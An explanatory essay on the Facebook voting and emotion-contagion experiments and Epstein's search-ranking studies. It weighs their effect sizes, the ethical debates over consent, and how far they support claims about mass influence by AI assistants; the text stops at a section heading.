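# The Facebook voting, Facebook emotion and search-ranking experiments as precedents for mass influence by AI

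## The three experiments and how to read their results

Between 2010 and 2014, researchers ran three sets of experiments on whether a digital system can change what large numbers of people do, write or prefer. Two took place on Facebook. One tested a message that urged Americans to vote, and the other changed how much emotional content users saw in their friends' posts. The third set used an imitation search engine to test whether the order of search results could sway undecided voters.

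The experiments are often cited in arguments about the power of online platforms, where one company decides what a very large number of users see. More recently, people have cited them in arguments about AI, reasoning that if one message or one ranking can shift a population, an AI assistant that talks to the same population every day might shift it further. How strongly the studies support that idea depends on what each one changed, what it measured and how large the effects were.

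### What each experiment did

The voting experiment ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. A team from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego randomly divided all the adult US users who opened the site that day, about 61 million people, into three groups. About 60 million saw a notice that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the notice without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no notice. The team then matched 6.3 million users to public records to get validated votes, meaning votes confirmed in the records rather than just reported by the voter. Bond, Fariss and colleagues reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (September 2012) that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the notice with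 pictures than among people who saw no notice. They estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them from close friends of people who saw the notice.

The emotion experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012, but its results came out only in June 2014. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotional contagion, the passing of an emotional state from one person to another, could happen without direct contact. Their subjects were 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Facebook's software left some of friends' positive posts out of the News Feed, the main page of friends' updates, for some users, and some of the negative posts for others. The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly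 fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Adam Kramer, the Facebook data scientist on the team, said the effect was about one emotional word fewer per thousand, according to Lorenzetti (2014), in *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users’ emotions*. The users had not known about the experiment, and news of it set off a public argument about consent.

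In August 2015, Epstein and Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, which described five search experiments with a total of 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) sets out the usual procedure in *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates in a real election and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine built to look like Google, and answered the same questions again. All participants could open the same 30 results, but the order differed by group. One group saw pages favourable to one candidate at the top, another saw pages favourable to the rival at the top, and a control group saw a balanced order. Four experiments asked Americans about Australia's 2010 election, and the fifth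 recruited undecided voters in India during the 2014 national campaign. The main claim was that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, though the shift in the Indian experiment was 10.6%.

No search company took part in this work. It shows what a ranking could do to people who rely on it for a few minutes, but it contains no evidence that Google or anyone else has favoured a candidate. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a later paper on vote reminders, acknowledges that simulations "only measure possibilities" and that finding out what a company actually does takes other evidence, such as leaked documents or monitoring of what users receive. The Facebook experiments are different because Facebook changed what its users saw.

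### Reading the numbers

A randomised experiment could test whether a morning reminder makes users of a step-counting app walk more. If the app had 2,000 users, its owner could assign 1,000 of them at random to get the reminder and leave the other 1,000 without it. The two groups should then be similar in age, fitness and keenness, and also in things nobody thought to measure. If they later differed, the only possible explanations would be the reminder and chance. Comparing users who switched the reminder on with users who left it off would be misleading, because keen walkers are more likely to switch it on. A randomised experiment is usually called an A/B test when a company uses it to compare two versions of its own product.

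Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users without a reminder reach their daily goal, and 510 of the 1,000 users with one do. The share is 50% without a reminder and 51% with one, which is an increase of one percentage point, or 2% in relative terms.

Published figures mix percentage points with relative percentages. Bond and colleagues write that friends' pictures made users 2.08% more likely to click the "I Voted" button, but the shares who clicked were 20.04% and 17.96%, a difference of 2.08 percentage points and a relative rise of nearly 12%. Their 0.39% for actual voting is also in percentage points. The search figures are relative. Epstein and Robertson count how many people in the biased groups chose the candidate favoured by the rankings before and after searching, and report the percentage increase, which they call vote manipulation power (VMP). If half of a group chose that candidate before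 searching, a VMP of 20% means that 60% did afterwards, a gain of ten points. In that case, comparing "20%" with "0.39%" makes the search effect look twice as large relative to the voting effect as it was, although it is still far larger.

The app's extra ten users could still be due to luck. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Here the usual 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points, which includes zero, so the owner cannot rule out that the reminder does nothing. With 200,000 users and the same one-point difference, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 points, and luck alone would be a very poor explanation.

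Facebook repeated the voting experiment in 2012. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) first estimates a rise in turnout of 0.17 points, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.40. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 removed some of the noise and gave an estimate of 0.24 points, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.44. Only the second interval excludes zero, but the two cover nearly the same range, so it would be a mistake to read the first as "no effect" and the second as proof of a new one.

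For outcomes without a natural yes or no, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. Say the app's users average 7,060 steps a day with the reminder and 7,000 without it, and the standard deviation is 3,000 steps. Then d is 60 divided by 3,000, or 0.02. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. His paper *A Power Primer* explains that a medium effect should be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer. Statistics notes from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, repeat a suggestion to call anything under 0.1 very small, and advice to judge effects in context where possible. The largest effects in the emotion experiment had a d of 0.02. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15, that would be a difference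 of 0.3 points.

Nobody would notice 60 extra steps, less than a minute's walk, when daily totals vary by thousands. A large experiment can still detect them, because individual ups and downs increasingly cancel out as more people are averaged. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. Cohen calculates that a d of 0.2 requires 393 people per group for an 80% chance of detection at the usual significance threshold. A d of 0.02 would need about 39,000. The emotion experiment had about 155,000 in each condition. Bond and colleagues suspect that earlier tests of online voting appeals may have found nothing because their samples were too small.

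For the same reason, "statistically significant" tells a reader little about either Facebook result. The phrase means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large if the true effect were zero. But as Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, argued, real effects are almost never exactly zero, so a large enough sample will make nearly any comparison significant. His example was a news report of a significant link between height and test scores in nearly 14,000 children. With that many children, he worked out, even a correlation of 0.0278 would pass a strict test, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If height caused intelligence at that rate, raising a child's IQ from 100 to 130 would take about 14 feet of extra growth. (The actual correlation turned out to be about 0.11, which brings the figure down to three and a half feet.)

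An average also doesn't show how a change is spread across people. A rise of 0.39 points in turnout means that, on balance, about four more people voted out of every thousand who saw the notice. Those four went from not voting to voting, while the notice may have had no effect on nearly everyone else. The drop in positive words could come from a tiny change in most users or a large change in a few, and the group averages don't show which.

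### Acts, expressions, preferences and values

The Facebook voting experiment measured an act, casting a ballot. The Facebook emotion experiment measured the words people used in status updates, which may not match what they felt. The search-ranking experiment measured which candidate people said they would choose that day, a stated preference they could change without consequence. All three measures differ from values, which are what a person cares about or thinks right, such as loyalty, fairness or the duty to vote at all.

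The voting experiment provides evidence that what people click can differ from what they do. Clicking "I Voted" tells friends that the user voted. Bond and colleagues therefore treat it as self-expression, because people may click to be seen as voters. Adding friends' pictures to the notice raised clicks by 2.08 percentage points but validated votes by only 0.39 points. A study that measured only clicks would have reported an effect about five times as large as the effect on voting.

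The gap between preferences and actions is wider in the search experiments, because no one tracked real votes. The American participants could not have voted in the Australian election, which was long over. Epstein and Robertson also acknowledge that the shift in preferences may have been temporary, since attitude changes in a laboratory sometimes last only hours.

None of the three experiments measured people's values, and all of their results could occur without a change in values. A reminder can bring out people who already believed in voting but would have forgotten. A voter who switches candidates after ten minutes of reading slanted search results may care about the same things as before but have a different view of which candidate would deliver them. Demonstrating value shaping, meaning a change in what people care about or think right, would take other evidence, such as judgements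 that stay changed for months and carry over to questions the source never raised.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the search method to questions a little closer to such matters: whether AI is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of participants who picked the view favoured by their search results rose by between 17.8% and 30.9%. But the study included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic, and it asked for their opinions again immediately after the search. It therefore measured opinions that were still forming rather than settled values.

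### What it means to call an experiment a precedent

An experiment serves as a precedent, in a looser sense than the legal one, when someone uses an influence that researchers have measured to infer a larger one that nobody has measured. Epstein and Robertson did this in 2015 with the Facebook voting study. They repeated legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that Facebook could flip an election by prompting only one side's supporters to vote. The real message had gone to users regardless of party, so the experiment showed that a reminder can raise turnout, and the partisan effect is inferred from that result.

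In his testimony, Epstein says his research on answer boxes and personal assistants shows the power that these "(and hence AIs)" have over opinions and votes. That research, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, builds directly on the search experiments. A later paper on repeated exposure to biased content, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, opens by linking older worries about online companies to the arrival of ChatGPT.

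Reasoning from the three experiments to an AI system that shifts a whole population's values requires five assumptions. The original effects must be real, and a conversation must influence people at least as strongly as a notice, a feed or a list of links. The effects must also last or build up, and whatever moved votes, words and candidate choices must be able to move values too. Finally, a single source must give everyone it reaches the same push in the same direction. The voting message came close to that, since about 98% of the users in the experiment saw the same notice. The other two experiments pushed different groups in opposite directions by design.

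Any of these assumptions could fail while the others hold. The inference can also underestimate an assistant's influence, because one notice on one day, or fifteen minutes with a search engine, is much less exposure than months of daily conversation with an assistant.

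## Four views of what the experiments show

People who accept the same figures from these experiments draw different lessons from them. Some see evidence that a platform could decide elections. Others think the effects are too small, or too dependent on artificial conditions, to matter much. Critics of the emotion experiment mostly cared less about its effect size than about Facebook changing what people saw without telling them. A few scholars defended the experiment, arguing that platforms change what people see all the time, usually without publishing the effects.

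### Scale turns small effects into power

In June 2014, Zittrain published *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* in The New Republic. He compares the 340,000 extra votes that Bond and colleagues estimated with the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, in 2000. He imagines a close election in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours one candidate. Facebook can infer many users' party from the pages they have "liked", even if they have never stated it. In Zittrain's scenario, it shows the voting message to tens of millions of people but leaves out those who probably support the other candidate.

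The message in this story could be as weak as it was in 2010, and it doesn't have to change anyone's mind about the candidates. Sending the reminder to only one side's supporters adds votes for that side, without the opposing votes that would cancel out many of them if everyone received it. Zittrain calls this "digital gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. He uses the term for any case in which a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda.

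Much of the article explains why the usual checks would fail. When a company puts a political message on its home page, everyone can see it, and angry users can leave. Google did this in January 2012 to protest an online piracy bill, which Congress later shelved. A news feed differs for each user and has no standard version for comparison, so a company can adjust it without the same risk. In Zittrain's scenario, the people with the best reason to complain never receive the message and may not know it exists. The companies' terms also let them arrange feeds as they like, so they might not have to announce anything.

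Zittrain presented this as something that could happen and did not accuse Facebook of doing it. WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, quoted him as saying he would rather act when it is too early to tell than when it is too late. But he opposed new laws because he thought the US constitution rightly protects a company's freedom to choose how it presents content. He wanted companies to become "information fiduciaries", an idea he took from legal scholar Jack Balkin. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must not use what clients confide for unrelated purposes. Platforms that accepted this status would promise never to personalise content to serve their own ideological goals, perhaps in return for tax breaks or legal immunities.

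Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a broader argument in *Engineering the public* (2014). Zittrain's example is one button on one day, while Tufekci describes several developments that reinforce each other, including computer models that outsiders cannot inspect, persuasion techniques from behavioural science, experiments run in real time, and new power brokers who own the data or the platforms. An organisation with all of these can try many messages, keep the ones that work and send each to the people most likely to respond, so no single message needs to be powerful. Tufekci also worried about the effect on public debate when campaigns send political messages to each voter privately, because nobody else can see or answer them.

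Epstein has made the boldest claims. In their 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson give a formula for the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn in a two-candidate race:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is the percentage rise in support for the favoured candidate. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W is 2%. If the undecided voters initially lean equally towards both candidates, a VMP of 25% lifts the favoured candidate's share among them from 50% to 62.5%, which means one in eight has switched. The online undecided make up 8% of the electorate, so 1% of all voters have switched. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, a switch by 1% of voters moves the margin by two percentage points.

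Epstein's best-known number comes from the same paper, in which he and Robertson observe that nearly 25% of national elections worldwide are won by margins under 3%. They conclude that biased rankings "could conceivably" affect a substantial number of elections. The 25% is therefore the share of elections that were close. By the paper's formula, biased rankings could change the outcome of all of them only if the inputs were larger than those in the example, such as 15% undecided instead of 10%.

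Epstein's later wording is much stronger. In a Politico article quoted in The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), he says Google has the power "right now" to flip more than 25% of national elections. In *The Power of Big Data to Control the Outcome of Elections* (2016), written for a symposium at the London School of Economics, he says the experiments suggest that Google has already been deciding the outcomes of that share of elections for several years. In a later version on ProMarket, he says it has "likely" been doing so.

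The claim that search rankings have influenced elections, and not only that they could, doesn't rest on evidence of deliberate interference. *Search Engine Agendas*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Epstein admitted there was no evidence of any search company ever trying to manipulate election rankings. It also quotes Google's head of search, Amit Singhal, denying that the company had ever re-ranked results on any topic to manipulate users' sentiment. Epstein argues that nobody has to intend the bias. Google's algorithm has no rule that gives candidates equal prominence, so in almost any election one of them will rank higher. Higher placement wins that candidate supporters, and their interest may push the favourable pages higher still. Epstein and Robertson call this a digital bandwagon effect and describe their mathematical model of it as highly conjectural.

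Epstein applied this reasoning to the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Google's data showed far more search interest in leaving than in remaining. He calculated that if the search results leaned the same way, they could have shifted between 239,000 and 956,000 votes and created a winning margin averaging 4.1%, close to the actual 3.8%. But he had no data on the results themselves, so the match shows only that his explanation is possible. He made more direct claims about the United States, telling senators in 2023 testimony that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024.

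Epstein's case for treating search differently from newspapers or television is stronger than these totals. A candidate whom one television channel treats badly can advertise on another, but a candidate who ranks badly on a search engine that nearly everyone uses has no equivalent alternative. Epstein and Robertson compare this to a country where Fox News is the only television network. They cite a 2007 study by economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who estimated that Fox News shifted 10,757 votes in Florida in 2000 even with competitors on air, about 20 times Bush's margin there. Epstein adds that people have learned to trust the top result because it is nearly always right when they look up a simple fact.

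Some people who take this view still worry, despite the lack of evidence that a company has abused its position. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who was then advising Google on privacy rules, told Communications of the ACM that nothing wrong had happened so far, but that relying on this was "like keeping your fingers crossed".

### The effects are overstated or cancelled out

Two statisticians, Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung, replied to Epstein in the Daily Beast. They thought at first that a 20% shift in any group of voters was ridiculous, and expected to find noisy data from which the researchers had picked a few lucky results. Instead, they found that all 60 comparisons across the five experiments went in the predicted direction. They accepted that the effect was consistent and strong, and said they would not have predicted it.

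Gelman and Fung object to what the experiments measured. Participants answered the same questions before and after a search, so they could reasonably assume that the researchers expected them to update their views, and their second answers may have done little more than repeat what they had just read. The rankings were also more lopsided than those in a real search would be. Participants had to reach the fourth or fifth page of results to find anything that strongly favoured the other candidate. Epstein had written in Politico that weeks or months of biased rankings would "undoubtedly" have a larger effect than one session. Gelman and Fung call this poor science, because the effect of an artificially strong push, given in isolation, cannot show what happens in a real campaign. They don't doubt that search results influence voters to some extent, as newspapers and television do.

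*Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a short commentary on the Indian experiment from the US think tank Brookings, questions the extrapolation from participants to an electorate. It points out that Epstein and his colleagues assume the same effect for every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The second point applies to the formula, which counts everyone with internet access. Epstein and Robertson can partly answer it, since 86% of the participants in their large US experiment said they had used a search engine to look up candidates. But they recruited those people online, so the figure for all voters is probably lower. Brookings also calls biased information "old news", since media outlets have long slanted their coverage and endorsed candidates.

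Other information may also weaken the effect. Tim Groeling, a communication scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in WhoWhatWhy's *Could Google Sway Election Outcomes?* that advertisements, news coverage and friends' comments may minimise it in a general election. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment because they thought familiarity with the candidates and exposure to a campaign might weaken or even remove the effect. The shift there was much smaller than in their American experiments.

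These replies fit a general finding in political science that campaigns persuade few people in general elections. In a 2018 review of field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman put the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in US general elections at about zero. The usual explanation is that most voters have a settled party loyalty and have already heard the main arguments by the time a campaign reaches them. Both sides also campaign, and the effect of any one message tends to fade before election day. Someone who knows this literature will expect a large shift in the laboratory to shrink outside it, even if the experiment was sound.

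Sceptics can make a similar case about the emotion experiment, which had very small effects on word counts. *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), the Laboratorium's list of responses to the experiment, includes psychologist John Grohol's "Emotional Contagion on Facebook? More Like Bad Research Methods". On this view, people who argued publicly about Facebook controlling moods credited the company with a power that its own data did not show.

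### The wrong is hidden control without consent

Legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who compiled that list, published *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014) on his blog as news of the emotion experiment spread. Kramer and his co-authors had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy. Grimmelmann calls such consent a legal fiction that exists to make online services workable. Informed consent in research means telling people what the study is for, what it will do to them and what the risks are. It also means giving them someone to contact and letting them refuse without penalty. Facebook's policy said only that the company might use people's information for purposes including "research".

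The researchers had also stressed that software did all the sorting and counting, so no person read anyone's posts. Grimmelmann argues that this would be a good defence if they had only observed people, because the main danger then is that the wrong person sees something private. But for a week they had changed what users saw, giving them a more negative or more positive picture of the world that seemed to come from their friends. He writes that nobody would call a drug trial harmless just because only a computer knew who had received the placebo.

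Grimmelmann also answers the objection that Facebook and its advertisers manipulate people every day. He says research on human subjects has its own rules, and a company that does such research shouldn't escape them just because it behaves the same way elsewhere. He gives more weight to the point that Facebook labels its advertisements, however imperfectly, while nothing told users that their feeds were part of a test. He thinks people who find the experiment no worse than Facebook's normal conduct should conclude that the normal conduct is unacceptable. The problem, he writes, is "our astonishingly low standards for Facebook and other digital manipulators".

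Grimmelmann's argument is better without his claim that the experiment made people sad, because a count of words cannot establish that. His objection on consent doesn't depend on it. A secret drug trial would be wrong even if the drug turned out to do almost nothing, because the researchers would still have used people who had no chance to say no.

Grimmelmann's later article, *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), also covers the dating site OkCupid, which had deliberately matched incompatible people to see how they reacted. In it, he describes a danger he calls "IRB laundering". Universities must send research on people to an institutional review board (IRB) for review before it starts, but most private companies have no such duty. A university researcher could therefore avoid the requirements for both review and informed consent by letting a company do enough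 of the work. Grimmelmann considers preventing this the most urgent priority.

Technology researcher danah boyd asked why this study had caused such anger. In *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?*, written in July 2014, she notes that A/B tests are common and that a whole industry produces emotional clickbait and calls it news. Publishers can say they promoted a story because it was popular, and people accept this because publishers never state an intention to manipulate anyone. Facebook's researchers had stated theirs in a scientific journal. She came to think that the outrage had little to do with the study itself. People were already uneasy about companies collecting and using their data, and the experiment gave them something specific to object to. She saw the underlying issue as power, since Facebook decides how its system works and its users have no say. If she is right, a consent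 form for one experiment would not solve most of the problem.

### Untested change is worse than tested change

Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment caused an international scandal, even though it affected only some users, ended after a week and led to a published paper. If Facebook had instead permanently shown everyone fewer negative posts because a manager thought users would like it, few people would have called that an experiment, and nobody outside the company would have learned what it did to users.

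Legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks this reaction is a mistake, which she calls the A/B illusion. She explains it in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), a law review article, and in a newspaper piece with psychologist Christopher Chabris, which she introduces in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015). People under this illusion are more suspicious of comparing A with B than of giving everyone A or everyone B, even when nobody knows which is better. They notice the experiment but forget that the existing practice is also untested. For example, Facebook introduced its original News Feed, a new way of spreading emotional material among friends, without knowing how it would affect anyone's mood.

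Intuition is a poor guide to which version does harm. Before the emotion experiment, some people suspected that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, while the contagion hypothesis predicted that such posts would make them feel better. Facebook was already choosing which posts to show, so it could not avoid the risk by leaving the feed alone. Asking users first could also have spoiled the test, because people who know that someone is studying their mood may write differently. Meyer concludes that a company that tests a change responsibly can be behaving better than one that imposes it on everyone, and may in some cases even have a duty to test. Her argument is strongest where either version would have been acceptable as a policy for all users. It does not justify testing something that a company could not decently do to anyone.

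Sociologist Duncan Watts, then at Microsoft Research, also defended the experiment, in a July 2014 article for The Guardian headed "Stop complaining about the Facebook study. It's a golden age for research". Companies, advertisers and politicians were trying to influence people long before this study. Watts is interested in what social scientists can now learn about such influence, because online platforms let them run controlled experiments on a scale that used to be impossible. Microsoft runs experiments of this kind, so he had a professional stake in the question.

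Psychologist Tal Yarkoni defends the Facebook emotion study by arguing that companies run thousands of such tests and publish very few, so attacking a published one encourages them to keep the rest private. In *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, a follow-up to an earlier post, he says he generally favours new rules on how companies use personal data. He objects to treating this study as the example of bad practice because he thinks any risk it added was tiny compared with the risk of using Facebook at all, which he also considers low.

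### Where the views conflict

Epstein and his critics disagree about what happens after the first exposure. Epstein and Robertson expect repeated exposure to biased search results to strengthen a preference, as repeated advertisements strengthen attachment to a brand. Gelman and Fung see no basis for that, and Groeling expects the rest of a campaign to dilute the effect. Experiments in which each person searches once and answers immediately cannot settle the question.

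They also disagree about whether other sources can offset the influence. Influences cancel when several sources push in different directions with similar strength, as rival campaigns do, but not when most voters depend on one source and cannot see that it is biased. The effect of a biased ranking therefore depends on how much of what voters learn comes through it, which the experiments did not measure.

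The evidence that persuasion is weak counts against Epstein much more than against Zittrain, because Epstein's argument depends on undecided voters changing their preferences. Zittrain's depends only on some people who already favour one side voting when they would otherwise have stayed at home, and the voting experiment measured an effect of that kind. A sceptic of Zittrain's argument would have to show that the turnout effect is unreliable, that a platform could not identify one side's supporters accurately enough, or that someone would notice.

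The dispute over consent is mainly moral, and better measurement would not end it. Yarkoni judges the emotion experiment by the risk it added, and so considers a tiny effect a good defence. Grimmelmann argues that people are entitled to know when someone is experimenting on them, however small the effect. Meyer and Grimmelmann agree that Facebook always shapes what its users see, but Meyer compares the experiment with an untested change imposed on everyone, while Grimmelmann compares it with the standards universities have to meet.

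Some of these positions are compatible. A person can believe that the emotion experiment had a trivial effect and that Facebook wronged the people in it. Grimmelmann concedes part of Yarkoni's point when he warns that strict limits on academic research would drive such studies into companies, where oversight is even weaker. Someone who shares Zittrain's fears also has a reason to want more published experiments, since outsiders know about the 340,000 votes only because Facebook ran a test and let academics report the result.

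## Whether a Facebook message brought more people to the polls

Bond and colleagues estimated that Facebook's 2010 notice produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 through its direct effect on people who saw it and about 280,000 through its effect on their close friends. The evidence for the direct effect is reasonably good, and a repeat of the experiment in 2012 strengthened it somewhat. The effect on friends is harder to measure, and turning it into a number of votes takes several extra assumptions. The notice probably raised turnout a little, but the estimated total could easily be wrong by a hundred thousand votes or more.

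### The 2010 experiment

The notice the team called the social message appeared at the top of the News Feed for 60,055,176 users. It included pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the "I Voted" button, a link to a tool for finding a polling place, and a count of the Facebook users who had already reported voting. Another 611,044 users saw the same notice without the pictures. The 613,096 users in the control group saw no notice. They had no button or link to click, so actual voting was the only behaviour the team could compare across all three groups.

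Public records in the United States show whether a person voted, but not for whom. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) explains how the team used these records without directly linking any user's profile to that user's vote. The researchers obtained voter files from 13 states that release full names and birth dates, sorted the people in each file into random groups of about five, and recorded only how many in each group had voted. Facebook sorted its users by the same rule, so a person who appeared in both data sets landed in the same group. One count gives almost no information about any individual. But a voter tends to land in groups with slightly more voters than average, so after dozens of rounds with new groups the researchers could estimate who had voted, with a target accuracy of 95%.

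The study had 6,338,882 matched users. Although the 5% error rate is larger than the effect, which was less than half a percentage point, errors unrelated to the notice cannot create a difference between the groups. They would hide about a tenth of any real difference, making the published effect slightly too small.

The 0.39-point rise in turnout over the control group has a standard error of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.02. If the notice had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if the team repeated the experiment. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.06 to 0.72 points.

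Turnout among people shown the notice without pictures was the same as in the control group, and Bond and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt appeals that only give information. However, the standard error of that comparison was 0.28, so the interval runs from about −0.55 to +0.55 points, and the notice could have had an effect as large as the social message's. The direct comparison between the two notices is better evidence that the friends' faces mattered. Turnout was 0.39 points higher with the pictures, with a standard error of 0.17. Chance is also a less likely explanation for the social message's lead, because two separate small groups would both have had to fall short of the large one.

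The 0.39 figure is an average over people who responded differently. Bond, Settle and colleagues (2017) later broke down the same data in *Social Endorsement Cues and Political Participation* and found that the effect of the friends' pictures varied with users' demographic and social characteristics. The average also includes people the notice could not have affected, such as those who had already voted by post or who opened Facebook after the polls closed.

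### How the team measured the effect on friends

The average user had 149 Facebook friends, many of them barely acquaintances. To find the close ones, the team counted how often each pair interacted on the site, through comments, messages, tags and so on, and ranked the friendships into ten bands. A survey in which users named their closest friends confirmed that friends in the top band were the most likely to be close in real life. The team then defined a close friend as anyone at or above the 80th percentile of interaction, which gave the average user about ten. (Ten friends out of 149 is about 7%, not 20%, and the article refers readers to its supplement for the details of the ranking.)

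Bond and colleagues call this cut-off arbitrary. The choice matters because the effect on votes was close to zero in the lower bands and was distinguishable from chance only in the top two, which are the bands the definition keeps. If they chose the cut-off after seeing that pattern, the result looks stronger than it is. They had a reason to expect the pattern, since earlier research had found that close friends influence each other more than acquaintances do, but they don't say in the article when they chose the cut-off.

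To measure the spillover, the team compared people whose friend had received the social message with people whose friend was in the control group. Friends often have similar voting habits, but the messages were assigned at random, so a difference between the two groups should come from the message. For each close friend who received it, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote.

Ordinary statistical formulas would overstate the certainty of that number. They treat every pair of friends as separate evidence, but the same person appears in many pairs, and friends tend to be alike in whether they vote, even without the message. The team therefore used a permutation test. They kept the real friendships and votes, shuffled the labels showing who had received which message, and recalculated the per-friend difference. Shuffled labels have no connection with anyone's behaviour, so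 repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance can produce in this network. The difference was between −0.181 and +0.174 points in 95% of the shuffles. The real figure, 0.224, is slightly outside that range.

Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, found a flaw in this test. Keeping everyone's vote fixed while shuffling the labels makes sense only if the message affected nobody, including the people who saw it, and the Facebook article reports that it did affect them. Athey and colleagues call the resulting p-values "not generally valid". They calculate that, in some simple cases not based on the Facebook data, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time could give them 20% of the time. The distortion depends on how large the direct effect is compared with the ordinary variation in whether people vote. The direct effect here was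 0.39 points, which is tiny by comparison, so the flaw probably made little difference.

The evidence on clicks is stronger. *Estimation of Monotone Treatment Effects in Network Experiments* (2014) uses the published counts to show that the friends' pictures caused at least 1,199,323 people to click "I Voted". A later paper, *Using Exposure Mappings as Side Information in Experiments with Interference* (2018), finds a similar effect of about two percentage points without assuming anything about how users influence one another. Neither paper covers actual votes. The 2012 article's claim in its abstract that the message reached "friends of friends" also depends on clicks, since the million extra actions it attributes to them were self-reported votes, not validated ones.

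Having one close friend see the notice raised a person's turnout by 0.224 points, more than half as much as seeing it themselves. This would be very hard to believe if it depended on changing the friend's own vote, because the notice changed so few of those votes. But a friend who was going to vote anyway could also influence others. A fifth of the people who saw the social message clicked the button, and their friends could then see their faces in the notice and reports of their voting in the News Feed. Users in the control group had no button to click. Bond and colleagues think conversations away from Facebook may also account for some of the effect.

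Evidence from outside Facebook shows that this kind of spillover can happen. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 experiment by political scientist David Nickerson on households with two registered voters. Canvassers asked whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle, and Nickerson then compared turnout among the housemates who had not come to the door. Bond and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that encouragement to vote can spread within a household. Such spillover is more likely between people who live together than among ten friends on a website.

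### From percentages to 340,000 votes

The 2012 article gives its totals without setting out all the arithmetic. Jones and colleagues give the formula in their 2017 article on the repeat experiment and say that they used the same method for 2010. For the direct votes it comes to:

0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 61,000

Multiplying the effect on turnout by the number of matched users gives about 25,000 extra votes. The 13 states contain about 40% of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 scales the result to the United States. Applying the same calculation to the ends of the 95% interval gives a range of about 9,000 to 114,000 direct votes.

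The formula assumes that the notice had no effect on users whom the team could not match to a voting record. This is cautious, because the team matched only about one in three users in those states. Many of the others were not registered, but some were registered under a different form of their name, and the notice may have affected them too.

For the indirect votes, the article gives the effect per close friend (0.224 points), the approximate number of close friends (ten), the combined effect per user (1.8 points) and the final total (282,000). The last two fit the formula:

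0.018 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 283,500

The step before that does not quite match the published numbers. Ten friends at 0.224 points each would raise a person's turnout by 2.24 points, which would make the total about 350,000. To get 1.8 points, the team must have used an average of about eight friends. The exact average and the details of this calculation are in the article's supplement.

The 40% figure is also uncertain. In their 2013 paper on the matching procedure, the researchers say they had about a third of all US voter records, but the 2017 article gives 40% for the same 13 states. Dividing by a third instead of 40% would raise the combined total from 340,000 to about 410,000.

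These discrepancies matter less than the assumption that every additional friend has the same effect. About 98% of users received the social message, so a person with ten close friends usually had nine or ten who had seen it. The data therefore show what happens when the last friend or two see the message. Estimating the total requires knowing what would happen if none of them had seen it, and the experiment had no such group. Aronow and colleagues raise the same problem with a study in Kenya in which half the households in each chosen village received cash. They write that it is not clear that such a study could show the effect of going from no households receiving cash to all of them. The Facebook total is too low if the first friend to report voting has most of the influence, and too high if people respond only once they see many friends voting.

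Even taken at face value, 340,000 votes is 0.14% of the voting-age population in 2010.

### The 2012 repeat

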